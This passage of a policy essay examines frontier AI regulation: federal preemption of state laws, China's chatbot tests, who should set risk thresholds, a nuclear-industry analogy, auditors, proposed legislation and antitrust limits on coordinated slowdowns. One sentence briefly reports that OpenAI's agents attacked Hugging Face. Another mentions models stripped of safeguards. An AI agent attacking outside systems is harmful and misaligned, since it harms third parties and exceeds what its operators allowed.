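A federal law could override the state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. On 11 December 2025, without waiting for Congress, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to act.

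Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have suspended state laws on the subject for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the elements that the California, New York and Illinois laws share, and then override state laws.

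The better argument for a federal override of state laws is that a catastrophe would not be confined to one state, and that only the federal government has classified knowledge of weapons to use in testing. The usual argument is that companies cannot comply with 50 different laws. That problem is still small for frontier safety, since New York copied most of California's text and a developer can meet both incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. It could grow if New York's office adds its own requirements.

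Timing is the main danger. Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws at once, while CAISI would need years to develop the evaluations meant to replace them. Until then, developers would have fewer enforceable duties than they do now. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal equivalent was working. SB 53 already takes a similar approach to incident reports, letting California accept a federal reporting system that is at least as strict.

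By early December Congress had not overridden the state laws, so SB 53 remained in force and the RAISE Act was due to take effect on schedule. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the mixture of state laws to survive, but think the change in control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump would still have to sign any such law, or Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

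### China tests for different harms

China has required assessments before release since August 2023, when its interim rules on generative AI took effect. A company that offers the Chinese public a service able to influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, regulators test chatbots and ask for changes before a launch, so the procedure works much like licensing. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

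The tests mostly concern what a chatbot says. TC260-003, a 2024 technical document that became the basis for a national standard in 2025, lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power or socialist values, discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial rights. It requires testers to put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

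The three Western laws contain no numbers like these, but the Chinese rules show that a government can set a pass mark for discrimination. The same method would be a poor guide to rare but catastrophic failures. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, which may be tolerable for rude or biased replies but not for working instructions for an attack on a hospital. A high refusal rate also does not show what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. This matters particularly in China, where several leading developers publish their models' weights.

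## Who should set the bar

China's regulators wrote the pass mark for chatbots there, while developers in Europe and the United States still choose most of the thresholds above which a frontier model is considered too dangerous to release. Critics want someone else to set these thresholds, but "setting the bar" covers four different jobs, and an organisation that does one well may be a poor choice for the others.

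### Four jobs behind one decision

Somebody has to choose how much risk is acceptable, turn that into a threshold, measure a model against it, and enforce the result. In the hospital example, four bodies could divide these tasks.

Suppose 1,000 beginners try to break into hospital networks each year, and 100 succeed without help from AI. A legislature decides that a new model may add at most ten successful attacks a year. That is a judgement about values, and a computer scientist is no better qualified to make it than a nurse. A standards organisation calculates that ten more successes would raise the rate from 10% to 11%, and sets the threshold at 11%. An independent laboratory then tests whether beginners who use the model exceed that rate. If they do, a regulator forbids the release until the developer has added safeguards.

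The laboratory would need nearly 15,000 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 11%, so the standards organisation would have to replace the threshold with something measurable, such as a maximum score on a test of writing exploits. A generous maximum could let through far more than ten extra attacks. Whoever writes the threshold can therefore loosen the limit the legislature chose without anyone noticing, unless they have to publish their reasoning.

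British MPs made a similar division in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The separate gaps they listed in British policy include the lack of defined acceptable risks, of legal powers to access models, of independent checks on safety claims, and of a power to stop.

| Job | Company safety framework | US scheme under Executive Order 14409 | EU code of practice |
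|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the acceptable risk | Developer | Not stated publicly | Developer, though the Commission can object |
| Set the threshold | Developer | National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | Developer |
| Measure the model | Developer, sometimes with outsiders | NSA and other agencies | Developer and independent evaluators |
| Enforce the result | Developer | Nobody, because the scheme is voluntary | European Commission |

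### Leaving it to developers

In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, argued that the companies building frontier AI had a corporate responsibility to make it safe. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, told the companies to go ahead and stop pretending they needed permission, according to *Mike Johnson Told the AI Companies to Regulate Themselves* (Saunders, 2026). Sacks also said that fears about AI were turning into "a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

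The case for letting developers set the bar is serious because they know their models best, see the test results first, and can quickly change a bad threshold.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses "race to the top" to describe how one company's standards might spread without any law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

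The obvious objection is that the company deciding whether a model is safe enough also earns money from releasing it. Amodei can reply that Anthropic has made real sacrifices. In November he disclosed that it had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. But Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and it set the length of the training delay itself.

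Mowshowitz (2026) makes a different objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that because a company has most influence over its rivals' safety practices when it leads, as Amodei admits, it also has to race on capabilities, which makes its rivals race harder. He considers that a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". Amodei no longer relies only on setting an example and now wants legislation, which he calls "the only way to ensure universal compliance".

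### Leaving it to an industry body

An industry body can pool its members' unpublished results and agree on a practice in months. Some politicians want companies to do more than share advice. An appeal on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) calls on all frontier developers to negotiate a joint framework for pacing AI development that third parties could verify. The appeal presents the framework as a supplement to government action, needed because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can respond.

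However, members of an industry body tend to agree on what they already do. The Frontier Model Forum describes its main report on capability tests as "a snapshot of current practices". Such a report is honest and useful, but it cannot require anything new. A member that would have to spend more under a stricter rule can also argue against it from inside the organisation.

Even so, setting the bar at common practice would raise standards at the companies below it. METR counted 20 companies that had promised at or after the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and only 12 had done so by December 2025. An industry body could do some good by getting the other eight to publish theirs. Getting the leaders to improve is harder, and supporters of industry bodies often cite an American example from another dangerous technology.

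### What nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the nuclear industry to set its own standards of excellence and police them, and by the end of the year the electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch the operators at work, compare what they see with INPO's standards and help grade the plant. INPO keeps its reports confidential but lets the industry's chief executives know how each plant did, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

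The companies accepted this because one more serious accident at any of them could have ended nuclear power for all of them. That is why the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years with little effect. Its owner made major changes only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. Companies took INPO's advice more seriously when they knew that the regulator might act if they ignored it.

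AI developers depend to some extent on each other's conduct, because a disaster at one company could easily bring strict rules for all. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should act as if the incident "had happened to them".

The AI industry mostly lacks the other conditions. Electricity companies in 1979 generally served separate areas, so a company didn't lose customers by helping a neighbour run a safer plant. AI companies compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival could learn valuable secrets. Nuclear inspectors also had a fairly good idea of what a well-run control room looked like. Reactors changed slowly enough to inspect every two years, whereas a frontier model may be obsolete within months.

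Every American reactor also needed a federal licence, which AI developers do not need. Developers abroad could ignore an American industry body, and some publish models that anyone can download. An AI version of INPO could still copy the inspections and the private grades. It would probably need hired inspectors instead of rivals' staff, and a regulator that could act when a company ignored them. Congress could create that regulator, but passing a law would not produce a reliable way to recognise a safe model.

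### Auditors, standards organisations and the NSA

Some people favor independent assessors because they don't want companies or officials to judge their own work. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, applies this argument to the US government. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director has a role both in setting the standard for a "covered frontier model" and in deciding which models meet it. The paper objects that this concentrates authority with no outside check, leaving nobody with the right expertise positioned to catch a mistake.

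To remedy this, it proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, a federal programme in which outside assessors examine a cloud service before the government authorises it.

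The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models. A bank or power company currently cannot tell how to qualify.

The proposal does well to choose assessors that are independent of developers. These centres have restrictions on outside work, so they do not need developers' money and gain nothing from any particular verdict. But the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. A centre might hesitate to tell its main customer that the NSA had set a bad threshold. An assessor with a different sponsor, or one that had to report its disagreements to Congress, would be a better check.

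Outside assessors elsewhere still lack agreed methods, and many depend on grants and free access to models. OpenAI's plan for federal law does little about the lack of agreed methods. As Khan points out, the plan is far more specific about overriding state laws than about the methods, thresholds and assessors that would replace them.

Deep access also brings security risks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that a company can reduce these risks by employing the auditors itself, though this makes them somewhat less independent.

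Supporters of auditing can answer that a profession develops by doing the work. Auditors could start by checking whether companies kept their promises, then take on harder claims as methods improve. Governments could pay them directly or fund them through a charge on developers like the one in New York. That would make auditors good at measuring, but it would not give them the authority to decide how many attacks on hospitals are acceptable.

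### Leaving it to governments

An elected government can speak for people who may have to bear risks they never agreed to take, in a way that a company or an auditor cannot. It can also bind developers that refuse to join an industry group or sign a code, and its testers can use classified information.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency. They compare the current situation to "technical debt", the problems that accumulate when programmers leave quick fixes in place. They argue that the US government has built up a similar "regulatory debt" by applying laws written for other industries and purposes to new technologies. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June fits this description, because officials used export controls to deal with a flaw in a chatbot's safeguards.

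The usual complaint about governments is that they are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. VandeHei and Allen (2026) observed in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Political pressure may be worse than delay. The White House can dismiss the head of its testing centre, and a government that wants its companies to beat China's has a reason to set a low bar.

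Dividing the work between a legislature and an agency reduces both problems. The legislature can choose the acceptable level of risk once, and the agency can update the thresholds as tests become outdated. If the agency publishes each change and its reasons, officials will find it harder to relax a threshold to please a company. Companies will still influence the agency sometimes, as they do every regulator. But voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk, and they have no similar power over a developer. Elected governments should therefore choose the level of risk and enforce it, even though they depend on others for much of the measurement.

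### The British plan to work by consent

Britain's institute has chosen a more modest role for now. In September 2026 the prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for the secure and transparent development of the most capable AI. In October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explained how the institute would contribute. The institute will work with developers and others on the practices it considers most urgent and hopes these will later inform formal technical standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

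The plan covers model development as well as the tests before release. UK AISI warns that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage it, and that risks now emerge during development.

This approach has practical advantages. Developers are more likely to discuss a failed safeguard with an adviser than with an inspector who can fine them. The institute can also publish a practice, see whether it works and revise it before anyone turns it into law. It already works with the American testing centre, which could help keep the two countries' methods compatible.

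However, a developer can ignore a practice it finds too expensive. UK AISI also relies on companies' goodwill for access, which gives it a reason not to recommend anything they would strongly resist. In a report five weeks later, the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treated the lack of a legal right of access as a gap. The two positions are compatible if Parliament gives the institute a right to test models while the institute keeps developing its standards by consent. Britain would still need a minister or regulator to enforce any threshold that companies had to respect.

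### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an early outline for American legislation. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a wider effort to pace frontier development. The first three are about measuring risk.

The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or a release. Anthropic's June framework let the government block deployments. Together, these measures go further because they also cover internal use.

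Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with it. If a model helped someone attack a hospital because its developer had failed to take reasonable care, the hospital could still sue even if the developer had passed every required test. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

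OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal on the same day, calling for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each limit.

### Would stricter rules favour large developers?

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that those costs are too high for the many small custom models that businesses now build.

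If the rules apply to everyone, compliance would take a larger share of a small company's revenue than a large one's. Suppose it costs $25 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.05% of it, and a startup with revenue of $100 million would spend 25%. A business with 50 custom models would be even worse off if it had to test each one separately.

Anthropic's June framework avoided most of this. According to Quartz (2026), it applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The startup in the example would be exempt. A company just over the revenue threshold would be the most likely to suffer. With revenue of $510 million, it would spend about 5% of that on compliance, nearly a hundred times the giant's share. Congress could reduce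 that gap by paying for the government's tests or charging developers in proportion to their revenue.

In October, Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic wrote. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his view that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He objected to its threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. Many startups can raise that much, so Sacks is right that compute alone is a poor test of a company's size, and a bill that uses it also needs a revenue or spending condition.

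Such a condition would reduce safety because it would exempt small companies, whose models can be as dangerous as those of large companies. As VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly those people can download and strip of their safeguards. Legislators could instead require every developer to run a short, cheap test for the worst dangers, and require more expensive tests only for models whose results show alarming capabilities.

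Another version of the capture charge concerns who writes the rules. The conservative columnist Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big companies do not need to capture these regulations because they created them. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, writes from the left that regulation is necessary but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

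This criticism is harder to answer. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would demand less of it than of its rivals. Amodei also wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But other parts of his plan would hurt Anthropic. A waiting period does the most harm to a company whose models are speeding up its own research, and continued liability shields none of the leading developers.

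A rule that benefits its author can still be a good one. Legislators can reasonably use what companies know about how models fail, but they should get the figures for acceptable risk, exemptions and waiting periods from people who do not sell the models.

### Agreements between rivals to delay a release

Until a law exists, developers could agree among themselves to hold back dangerous models, but competition law makes that risky. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals not to release better products before a certain date looks a lot like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

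Under US antitrust law, safety may not be an adequate defence for an agreement to delay AI models. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful.

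Much other cooperation is legally safer. Companies can usually share warnings about a jailbreak or develop a common test, as long as each decides for itself what to release. Courts generally judge such arrangements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and describes several existing routes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Competition law doesn't stop a company from delaying its own model, so Sacks was right that one developer needs no permission to slow down alone.

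AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and freedom from antitrust law. The two requests are less contradictory than he suggested, because an exemption could cover the time before regulation arrives. But an exemption without regulation would let the largest companies decide how fast the whole industry moves, with no public oversight.

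Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. One cited a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Many would still welcome guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan.

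A letter like that would not protect companies from private lawsuits. One filed in September accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Whatever its merits, the case gives company lawyers a reason to keep their clients out of any joint promise to wait. If Congress required the wait, developers would not need an agreement with their rivals.
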